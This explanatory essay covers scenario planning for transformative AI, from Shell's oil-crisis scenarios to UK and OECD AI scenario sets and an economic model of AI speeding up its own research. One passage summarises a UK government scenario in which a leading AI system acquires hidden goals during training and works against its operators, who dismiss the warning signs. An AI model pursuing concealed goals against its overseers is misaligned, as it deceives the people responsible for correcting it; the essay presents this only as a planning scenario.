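# Scenario planning for transformative AI, and how unlikely futures can become likely

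## What is scenario planning, and why does transformative AI strain it?

In scenario planning, planners write several accounts of how the future might go and test their plans against each one. The method developed as an alternative to planning on a single forecast. A planner who works from one forecast chooses the future that looks most probable and drops the rest. This saves effort and usually does no harm, but it leaves the planner unprepared if one of the dropped futures happens. In January 1971, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell produced a study that allowed for no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* by the company's former chief economist, Jefferson (2022). The price quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

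Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this difficulty worse. Some researchers expect AI to speed up research, in which case developments that look a century away could arrive within a decade. Many planners find that improbable and leave it out of their scenarios. They may be right, but oil planners in 1971 also had reasons for dismissing a future that later occurred.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners use to test plans. It need not be a prediction. A forecast is a claim about how likely a stated event is, or when it will happen, and people can later check it against what happened. "There is a 20% chance that oil will cost more than $10 a barrel in 1975" is a forecast. A scenario might describe a world in which oil-exporting countries cut production and importing countries compete for what is left. A refinery owner can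 learn from it even if nobody has estimated how likely it is.

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) documents that specialists in futures studies openly admit to confusion over what "scenario" means. Some writers use the word for a sequence of events leading from the present to some later point, while others use it for the later state of affairs alone. Both uses go back to the people who made scenario planning famous.

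### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn, a physicist, joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so generals had little experience to draw on, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes how the field fell to theorists like him. During the 1950s Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that Kahn stressed the sequences were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities.

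Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and the institute's *The Use of Scenarios* explains the reasoning behind scenario planning. A scenario should be plausible, because policy-makers will otherwise ignore it. But an analyst who considers only the most probable developments will miss a good deal. Many past events seem plausible today only because they occurred, and "a man who knew no history might not believe any" of them.

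Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, met Kahn in 1965 and joined the group's planning team in London in 1971, as Turnbull (2022) recounts in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*. At the time, Shell's planning system forecast six years ahead by extrapolating from the past. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that he thought such forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right, since tomorrow mostly resembles today. Managers came to rely on them, and they failed at the turning points where a whole strategy could become obsolete. In one of his examples, the median of five prominent forecasts from the summer of 1981 was for US output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

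Wack's remedy was to separate what was already settled from what was still uncertain. He called the settled things predetermined elements. For example, if heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days. His team looked for predetermined elements in the oil market by examining each exporting country, and found that none had both very large reserves and a pressing use for more revenue. Countries like Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil but had little reason to, while demand from the importing countries was climbing fast. The team concluded that a disruption was coming and that only its date, size and aftermath remained uncertain.

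In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, an oil supply disruption arrived with the price negotiations due in 1975. In the second, enough oil kept flowing, and the team spelled out what that would take. One version, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once, although Shell's own exploration staff gave each province only about a 30% chance. It also required exporters to sell off their reserves for money that inflation would erode. Finally, no war or accident could call for spare capacity, because there would be none. The exercise suggested that continued expansion, which the managers had taken to be the safe assumption, was the least likely of these futures.

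### What Shell's scenarios anticipated

In a generous but popular account, the management magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 energy crisis, the 1979 oil price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

Shell's record for 1973 is more modest. Its planners foresaw this kind of event but had the date wrong by about two years, since the embargo began in October 1973. They also underestimated the price rise. In "Energy Crisis", the highest-priced scenario in their January 1973 scenario book, oil reached only $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson recalls giving Shell's then chairman a best guess of $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with it, though he wrote this down half a century later. In a further report in May 1973, Shell warned of a threat to the industrialised world and called its own scenario an extreme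 assumption. The best-known image from the period, of a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend, is hard to date. Wack places it in the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says the term "the Rapids" first appeared in a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo.

A company can also foresee an event without acting on it. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for the disruption in the months after the presentations, which shocked him. He decided that his real task was to change managers' assumptions, and that a well-made document could not do this alone. Historians disagree about how far he succeeded. Turnbull reports fellow historian Bretton Fosbrook's doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, but argues from Wack's papers that they had some influence. He adds that other oil companies were also warning governments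 of shortages.

Some of that influence was expensive. The early scenario work pointed towards coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. It left the venture in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, is more critical still. It describes how a myth grew around Wack's claims, and argues that the scenarios also helped Shell present itself to governments and the public as a responsible guardian of the world's oil. The case is therefore weak evidence that scenarios predict well, though its defenders mostly do not claim that they do. A retrospective in Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell-style planning was never really about prediction. It is easier to defend the claim that in 1972 Shell's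 directors were discussing a future that the price study of early 1971 had not allowed for.

### Three kinds of scenario

Many arguments about scenarios start because people judge one kind by the standards of another. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered.

A predictive scenario addresses what will probably happen. One example is AI 2027, a detailed story of the arrival of superhuman AI that its authors published in 2025 as their best guess. Kahn would have refused to call such a prediction a scenario, but many practitioners do.

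Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen. Wack's were exploratory, and so are the economist Anton Korinek's three scenarios for AI: business as usual, human-level AI in about twenty years, and human-level AI in about five.

A normative scenario describes a future to aim for and how to get there, as AI 2040 does. If that future is unlikely on present trends, the scenario can still be useful, because its author may well agree and want to know what would have to change. The same objection would be serious for a predictive scenario.

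### Transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or that greatly speeds up scientific and technological progress. This defines the AI by its effects and leaves its internal design open. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, compared the definitions in the literature and gave examples that don't require human-like general intelligence, such as a specialised system that remakes energy production. Transformative AI therefore differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for systems that match or surpass people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI might well be transformative, but so might a system that falls short of it.

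People disagree about how much less, and the answer affects every date they quote. Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that rapid social change might follow once a general system outperforms half of skilled adults. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed near-complete automation as the benchmark for a revolution. These two points could be years apart. Society also changes later than the day a laboratory has a system, since firms and governments have to adopt it first. Two people whose dates differ by ten years may therefore be forecasting different events.

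An AI timeline is a person's view of when transformative AI will arrive. The word can also mean a dated sequence of events, such as the release of an AI system, then a new law, then a crisis. AI 2027 is a timeline in the second sense, and a reader can accept its order of events while rejecting its dates.

A single year is a poor way to state a view about arrival. A probability distribution, which spreads 100% across all the possible years (and "never"), is better. Take an invented forecaster who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 25% by the end of 2032, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080, with 2031 as the likeliest single year. Three summaries of her view are in common use:

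- The mode is the single most likely year, 2031.
- The median is the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, 2040.
- The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, and runs from the end of 2029 to 2080.

A newspaper could report, with some basis, that she expects transformative AI in 2031 or that she expects it in 2040. The mode is the earlier date because the distribution has a long tail, since transformative AI could arrive many decades later than she expects but only a few years sooner.

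A fringe timeline is a course of events or an arrival date that most planners give a probability under about 10%. Arrival by the end of 2028 would be a fringe timeline if most planners shared this forecaster's view. The label describes opinion at a given moment and does not mean that the idea is foolish. A date can leave the fringe as evidence comes in.

### Why AI is a hard case

Good forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Many questions about transformative AI have no clear reference class. For example, Convergence Analysis points out that nobody can count how many times humanity has passed safely through such a transition and how many times it has failed. People usually compare the size of the change to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but those are only two cases.

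Expert opinion does not fill the gap. In a large survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave widely different answers to the same question and that the answers changed with its wording. They warned against treating even the averages as reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute instead had specialists debate "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and rewarded participants for persuading one another. After months of debate, the specialists still gave much higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and neither group had persuaded the other.

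Forecasts about AI have, however, been modestly better than guessing. One analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Another, by Mühlbacher and Scoblic, looked at a different set of AI questions and reached a more favorable conclusion. On yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. All of these results rest on data from 2023 or earlier, and forecasters may have improved since.

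Some other fields also lack reference classes and have experts who disagree. AI adds a less familiar problem because it may change the speed at which everything else changes. Planners generally fall back on trends when they lack anything better. Wack always included one "surprise-free" scenario, partly because managers needed to find their own outlook somewhere in the set. But projecting a trend in medicine or energy assumes something about how fast people do research. If AI systems took over much of the work of research, including research on AI, progress might run at several times the baseline pace, the rate we would expect without AI's help. At ten times the baseline pace, a hundred years of expected developments would take ten years.

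The oil shock upset one price and the damage spread from there, whereas a general acceleration would upset many trends at once, including those a planner had assumed would hold steady while she planned for AI. Extending the trend is then no longer the cautious choice, because it assumes that AI will not speed things up much. That assumption may be correct. Sceptics point out that experiments, factories and regulators all take time however clever the software is. A planner who finds this persuasive has good grounds for staying near the baseline, but she still has to argue for it.

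Planners also know less about transformative AI than Wack's team knew about oil. His team could reason from known reserves and from estimates of governments' need for money. Ted Newland, Wack's closest associate, once told Millett that Shell's scenarios depended so heavily on expertise in oil that he did not see how other businesses could use the method. Other businesses adopted it anyway, but nobody has comparable experience of an economy with transformative AI in it.

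### The case for scenarios as a complement

Given these difficulties, Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that AI policymakers cannot wait for forecasters to agree and should examine how their strategies would fare in several plausible futures. Its research agenda, *AI Clarity*, divides this work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. The agenda focuses particularly on "short timelines", in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years. Society would have the least time to prepare for these scenarios, so a mistake in them could do the most harm. The agenda chose them for this reason, not because early arrival is the most probable case.

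Weak forecasts are a reason to want help, but they do not prove that scenarios provide it. If nobody scores a scenario, it can be wrong for years without hurting anyone's reputation, and Shell's experience suggests that even a good scenario may fail to persuade most managers. Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, not a replacement, and acknowledges that forecasting may improve.

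It also treats scenario planning and forecasting as useful to each other. Working through scenarios can reveal which questions matter enough to forecast. A strategy that succeeded in every scenario would need no forecast, but such strategies are rare. Most will work in some futures and fail in others, so planners have to judge which group of futures is more likely. That judgment relies on the same uncertain probabilities that made scenarios attractive.

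## How are scenarios for AI built?

To test a strategy against several futures, planners usually build scenarios from a grid of uncertainties. They state the decision they face, list the uncertainties that bear on it, and choose a few possible values for each. They then rule out combinations of values that could not occur together, pick a handful of the remaining combinations that differ sharply, and write each one out as a story. Every step discards some futures, and an unusually fast or slow course for AI can be lost at any step. AI 2027 instead started from the present and worked forward.

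### From a decision to a list of uncertainties

Scenario planners start with the decision to be made because it determines what is relevant. An electricity company considering a new power station needs to know how many data centres there will be. It can ignore whether AI companions make teenagers lonelier, which a school inspectorate would need to consider.

General-purpose scenarios, like the five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), lack this filter. GO-Science wrote them for every department, so each has to work out the details for its own field. The Department of Health and Social Care took highly capable AI as a given and kept only the three scenarios in which it arrives. Its officials reasoned that the open question for the health service was how to deploy and govern such systems. This made the exercise more relevant to them, but they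 could not use it to find out how a health plan would fare if AI stayed unreliable and hospitals needed as many staff as before.

Scenario builders treat a factor as a key uncertainty if it is both influential and unsettled. Influential factors that are already settled, which Wack called predetermined elements, go into every scenario. GO-Science lists six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

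The planner then gives each uncertainty a few possible values. GO-Science uses scales from 1 to 5 and sets the ends at the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible by 2030. Planners choose these ends before they write any scenarios, and the choice limits how fast AI can advance in the fastest one.

### How the combinations multiply

The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values for each uncertainty. Korinek's three scenarios vary only the pace of progress, which takes three values, so there are three combinations and none to discard. This makes the pace hard to overlook, but everything else must either follow from it or stay the same across the scenarios.

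Many planners prefer to use two uncertainties with two values each, such as fast or slow AI progress and close or poor international cooperation. The four combinations become the scenarios. This two-by-two grid is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish between degrees of speed. A future in which current trends continue may count as "fast" along with one in which progress accelerates tenfold.

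Five uncertainties with two values each make 32 combinations, which is where GO-Science started in 2023. Hua and Belfield's framework for testing competition law against AI futures has 486, the number that one two-way choice and five three-way choices produce. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went much further. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of the transition, the kind of organisation that develops advanced AI and the strength of international governance. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives

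4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

The text mentions 47 values, but the multiplication uses 46. Going through every combination at one minute each, without sleeping, would take almost 29 years.

### Pruning by pairs

General morphological analysis is a technique for making such a grid manageable. Practitioners judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If two values cannot coexist, practitioners discard every combination that contains both. They call this step cross-consistency assessment.

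Checking pairs of values works because the number of pairs grows far more slowly than the number of combinations as dimensions are added. Kilian and colleagues give the example of four dimensions with four values each, which make 256 combinations but only 96 pairs. Their own grid has 15 million combinations but only 981 pairs of values from different dimensions. If a panel decides that AI cannot both take off fast and stay low in capability, that one judgment removes a sixteenth of the grid, or 944,784 combinations.

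The method can miss conflicts that involve three values at once. For example, heavy use of AI, scarce computing power and low prices could each occur with either of the others, but it is hard to see how all three could last together.

Panels may also prune combinations for the wrong reason. In 2023 GO-Science removed those that were "implausible or incoherent". An implausible combination is only unlikely, whereas an incoherent one contradicts itself. A planner who removes an implausible combination at this stage drops a fringe future without estimating its probability. Pruning left GO-Science with 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This was a reasonable way to get a useful set, but a vote may also favour futures that the voters already recognise.

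### Four scenarios from a survey

In a typical morphological study, a small group of specialists discusses the pairs. Kilian and colleagues thought knowledge about advanced AI was too limited and too disputed for this, so they ran a survey in which respondents rated each value individually. They received 79 responses on how likely each value was and 42 on its impact, meaning its effect on security and stability. Respondents ranged from staff at leading AI companies to people recruited through online forums.

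To score a pair, the researchers averaged the ratings of its two values. AGI, for instance, had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51. A competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race towards advanced AI and expect rapid change, had 0.50 and 0.55. The pair therefore scored about 0.6 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores. (Since the grid has only 981 pairs across different dimensions, some apparently entered more than once.) The user of such an algorithm chooses the number of groups. Kilian and colleagues settled on four and wrote a scenario for each:

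- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward, AI stays weak for decades and advanced systems arrive after about 2062.
- Accelerating Change has advanced AI arriving between 2042 and 2062, with technology giants growing more powerful than states.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks covers the same years, but the danger comes from large numbers of modest systems that organise themselves.
- Emergence is a fast takeoff before 2042, in a centralised project outside the West and in the middle of an arms race.

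The procedure never scored whole combinations, so these four were not chosen as the best of the 15 million. The average for a pair doesn't measure whether its two values are compatible, so two contradictory values would get a respectable score if each looked likely alone. The likelihood ratings are not ordinary probabilities. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI within 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151%.

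The sorting also seems to have produced some odd combinations. Respondents thought the United States or Europe was by far the most likely place for advanced AI to emerge, at 78%, yet the Emergence scenario is set in Asia. This is probably because respondents rated a Western origin as low-impact and an Asian one as high-impact, so the Asian origin was grouped with other high-impact values such as a fast takeoff. None of the four scenarios has a fast takeoff in an American company, which is how the UK government's fastest scenario begins.

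The results therefore depend heavily on who answered and when. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave widely varying ratings, while more experienced ones stayed nearer the middle, so a different mix of people could have produced different groupings. In 2022, an early arrival meant anything before 2042, whereas the official scenario sets published in 2026 end in 2030.

One advantage of a large grid over a small one is that it can produce futures nobody in the room would have proposed. Respondents considered an "ecology" of many interacting AI systems more likely than a single general system (66% to 51%). The scenario Shadow Intelligent Networks came from that result, and a two-by-two grid of fast or slow and safe or unsafe would have had no place for it.

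### Scenarios that fix the pace in advance

Recent sets of scenarios from institutions are much smaller and treat the pace of progress as an input. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), names its four scenarios after that pace. It measures progress by the length of task that an AI system can complete at least half the time, counted in the hours or days a human expert would need. The paper takes current lengths and doubling times from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks, and makes a different assumption about future progress for each scenario.

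| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Coding tasks, mid-2030 | General computer use, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their current speed | 24 days | More than a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | More than a month |

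Hobbs and colleagues then gave each pace a story that would explain it, reasons for and against it, and a historical precedent. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960 because of the sound barrier and rising drag, while DNA sequencing became cheaper at an increasing rate for two decades. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems help to develop better AI, but the 10% is an assumption rather than a calculation based on how much they help.

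Modest differences in these assumptions have large effects within five years. Slower doublings, for example, cut the coding figure from 24 days to two days. The accelerating assumption only makes sense over a short period. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about six years, which cannot literally happen.

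Progress Stalls is the slowest scenario in any of these sets, and it was the first to go out of date. It drew on evidence up to October 2025, and in it AI systems can handle four-hour coding tasks in 2030. By February 2026 the leading systems could already handle tasks of about 12 hours, according to METR figures that GO-Science cites. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

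At the fast end, Hobbs and colleagues include superintelligence, AI that surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks, as a speculative variant. None of their four main scenarios changes pace along the way, though they acknowledge that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The scenarios also cover little besides AI's capabilities, so planners have to add politics and the labour market themselves.

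### Five futures for the UK government

GO-Science supplies that context. It sorts its scenarios into three trajectories for capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and lets the other five uncertainties vary within them. These are the scores it gives in the headings of its stories:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
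|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and firms give AI little autonomy, so job losses stay within a few sectors. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but systems that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, which benefits both businesses and criminals.

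The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market, most firms automate, and British unemployment reaches recession levels while the profits go abroad.

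In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and its American operators dismiss the warning signs because China is close behind.

The grid assigns each scenario a trajectory before the story explains it, though the pace sometimes looks like a result of events in the story. Open Frontier slows down because conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and Take-Off speeds up because AI automates AI research. A reader cannot use these explanations to work out how severe a chip shortage would have to be, or how much research AI would have to automate, to change one trajectory into another.

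The GO-Science scenarios leave out several futures. In none of them does AI progress stall, since even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. None has a take-off before 2029. The only scenario with a take-off also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation, so an official could easily conclude that very fast progress must bring a loss of control and an arms race. GO-Science links them because safety measures tend to lag behind capability and powerful systems encourage rivalry, but it also says that powerful systems could push countries to cooperate. A fast and cooperative future is therefore consistent with its own account, and a department that wanted to know how to bring one about would have to write that scenario itself.

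GO-Science also considers what could happen after 2030 in its slow scenario, Slow Burn. It warns that a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later, because developers would keep looking for new methods while everyone else relaxed.

### What changed between the two UK sets

The office had written an earlier set of scenarios for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) made that set public. An annex to the 2026 report compares the two sets, giving a rare view of planners correcting their own scenarios.

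Of GO-Science's scenarios, the slow one changed most between 2023 and 2026. In the 2023 version, AI Disappoints, capabilities had improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint so conclusively, because companies would find new uses for existing systems even if the systems stopped improving much. In the 2026 version, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering, so a department that tested a plan against AI Disappoints still needs to test it against the current slow scenario.

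GO-Science also fixed an inconsistency in the old AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario, which combined widespread automation with an adoption score of only 3. It raised the score to 5 in Transformation Economy, reasoning that AI cannot displace workers across the economy unless a great many firms use it. Nobody had corrected the mismatch during the pruning, the vote or the expert review.

The first set deliberately left out largely favourable futures so that every scenario would give policymakers a problem to solve. GO-Science has since added Augmented Growth, which provides more balance, and merged two older scenarios into Take-Off to make room. Both older scenarios had the top score for capability, but one scored 1 for safety and the other 4. Take-Off scores 1 for safety. The merger made the story clearer, but it also removed the only future that combined extremely capable AI with fairly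 strong safety.

A difference of a single point means little. For example, the score for access in Slow Burn is 2 in the annex but 3 in the story itself. The scores are most useful for finding gaps, such as the one left by a safer take-off scenario that is no longer in the set.

### What games add

Whoever writes a scenario also decides how everyone in it reacts. In Take-Off, officials ignore signs that their AI system is working against them. Real officials might do the same, or they might shut it down within the hour, and more work on the grid wouldn't show which they would do.

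In a game, people take the roles of those officials and make their choices. The organisers describe a situation, the players respond, and the organisers work out the consequences and present the next situation. The RAND Corporation, Kahn's old employer, ran 26 games about AI under the title "Infinite Potential" between June 2025 and February 2026. If most groups of players escalate a crisis, a writer has better grounds for putting escalation into the story than if only one group does, because a single forceful person may have swayed that group. Games can also expose practical problems, such as three players each assuming that another has the authority to act.

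These games also have limits. The organisers still choose the opening situation and usually the pace of progress. Players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Even if all 26 groups reacted in the same way, that would be evidence about how people respond to such a crisis, not about how likely it is.

Planners who don't have time for a game can get part of the benefit by adding a shock to a written scenario. GO-Science suggests three kinds: the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work, the end of a trend that everyone expected to continue, or an event that nobody expected. For instance, departments tend to assume that rival AI companies will quickly catch up with any leader, so they could ask what would happen if one company stayed ahead.

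### A small worked set

Suppose a government has to decide in late 2026 how much to spend on retraining office workers up to 2032. Its planner picks three uncertainties. The first is whether AI progress will run below the baseline pace, at that pace or at several times that pace. The second is whether a few firms or most firms will use AI extensively. The third is whether AI will mainly help office workers or replace large numbers of them.

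This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 16 pairs to check. One pair can be ruled out immediately because AI cannot replace large numbers of workers across the economy if only a few firms use it extensively. Combining these two outcomes is the mistake that GO-Science corrected. The pair occurs once at each of the three paces, so removing it leaves nine combinations.

Other pairs may be unlikely but should stay because they are not contradictory. One is very fast progress without most firms adopting AI. GO-Science generally assumes that such progress would lead to wide adoption, but lists reasons why it might not, such as restricted access, legal barriers and organisations that are slow to change. Another is slow progress with heavy job losses, which is possible because firms might take years to make full use of existing systems.

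From the nine, she picks four that would put very different demands on a retraining budget:

| Pace of AI progress | Few firms use AI; it helps workers | Most firms use AI; it helps workers | Most firms use AI; it replaces workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below baseline | Long Wait | – | – |
| Baseline | – | – | Steady Squeeze |
| Several times baseline | Locked Door | – | Landslide |

In Long Wait, a small training programme is enough. Steady Squeeze needs a large one, but demand grows over several years, so the government can expand the programme gradually. In Landslide, demand rises almost at once, and AI may take over the new jobs before people finish training for them, so income support might help more than courses.

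Locked Door is the least familiar of the four, and none of the five UK scenarios resembles it. A short version might go like this. By 2029 AI systems outperform specialists at most office work, but insurers will not cover a decision unless a person has signed it, and the law reserves many tasks for licensed professionals. Offices look much as they did in 2026, and the finance ministry cuts the retraining budget because hardly anyone is applying. In 2031 the insurers change their terms, and within eighteen months firms automate work that AI has been able to do for years.

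A planner who had ruled out fast progress with low adoption as implausible would have missed this problem. The table still has a weakness, because it leaves out how the rest of the scenario could affect the three paces of progress. Firms that buy AI services help pay for the next generation of systems, so wide adoption could speed up progress. AI systems that do research could speed it up further, and move the government from the middle row of the table to the bottom one while its plan is still running.

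## Could AI change the rate of progress itself?

AI could raise the rate of progress if AI systems did much of the research that improves AI, because each improvement would speed up the search for the next. As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence that this is happening at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Economists who have tried to measure the effect think it is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but they are unsure, and the answer depends on numbers that AI companies mostly keep private.

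### Growth and acceleration

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, which keeps the doubling time constant. Something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites an extreme example from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Real growth must depart from such a curve at some point, so planners need to consider how far it could get before then.

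People also use "acceleration" for a single change of speed. Suppose AI went from doubling every year to doubling every six months and stayed there. Its speed-up factor, the number of years of baseline progress made in one calendar year, would be 2, and growth would be exponential again. A claim of a one-time speed-up like this is much weaker than a claim that doubling times will keep getting shorter, and it is much better supported by evidence.

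### A simple model of the feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This was an early version of the research feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. But an explosion does not follow automatically. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how self-improvement pushes progress forward while diminishing returns hold it back.

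A small model shows how the two forces combine. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given stock of computer chips. Let I be the total research input so far, from people and machines together. Then

S = I^r

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software gives the company more artificial researchers, or better ones, so new input arrives at a rate proportional to S. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

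- For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new input as the last.
- S is now twice as high as it was at the same stage of the last doubling, so input arrives twice as fast.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If r is exactly 1, they stay the same length, and if it is below 1, they get longer. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months:

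| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 52 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 57 months | 295 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take a little over four years in the top row and almost 25 years in the bottom one. With r at 0.5, they would take more than a thousand years. So a planner who knows only that r is "somewhere around 1" knows very little about when a given level of AI will arrive, even if she knows exactly how long the first doubling will take.

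Progress can continue without slowing down even when r is below 1, because companies can also hire more people and buy more chips. If those inputs grow exponentially, software will too, whatever the value of r. The parameter determines what would happen if AI had to sustain progress without additional people or chips.

### How large is r?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a "return to R&D", which corresponds to r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. A common estimate is that it triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the chips available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, the borderline between doublings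 that get shorter and doublings that get longer.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list other published figures for efficiency growth, ranging from 1.5 times a year for small systems, to 2.5 times for the largest ones, to 10 times for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those three figures give an r of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. At 2.1, the ten doublings in the table would take only 38 months. The figure for research effort is also uncertain. If effort had doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how they divide their research spending, which they mostly don't do.

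### What the model leaves out

In the model, only software limits research, but AI companies also need chips ("compute") to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many artificial researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, but the results so far are inconclusive.

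Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they help. Some evidence suggests that past improvements helped large systems far more than small ones. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would soon get no benefit from new algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the opposite possibility, in which software progress alone keeps accelerating. Limits on hardware would then do little to prevent very powerful AI from arriving suddenly.

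AI may also be unable to do some of the tasks that research requires. Anthropic has said that its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated that, under a standard economic assumption, this would raise the overall output of researchers who used to spend half their time coding by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The factor would be only 2.3 to 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up the less important code, and lower still if the new code is simply wordier.

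Other limits could end an acceleration after it has started. Software that already gets half the theoretical maximum speed out of a chip can only double its speed once more. Training data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce endless mathematics problems and keep the answers that check out, but this is much harder in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research that suit it and then the remaining parts limit overall progress.

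All these omissions make the simple model too fast, but it also leaves out a source of faster progress, since better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. According to World Commerce Review, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. Even a weak software loop could therefore contribute to a strong acceleration if revenue kept paying for more hardware.

### Has growth accelerated before?

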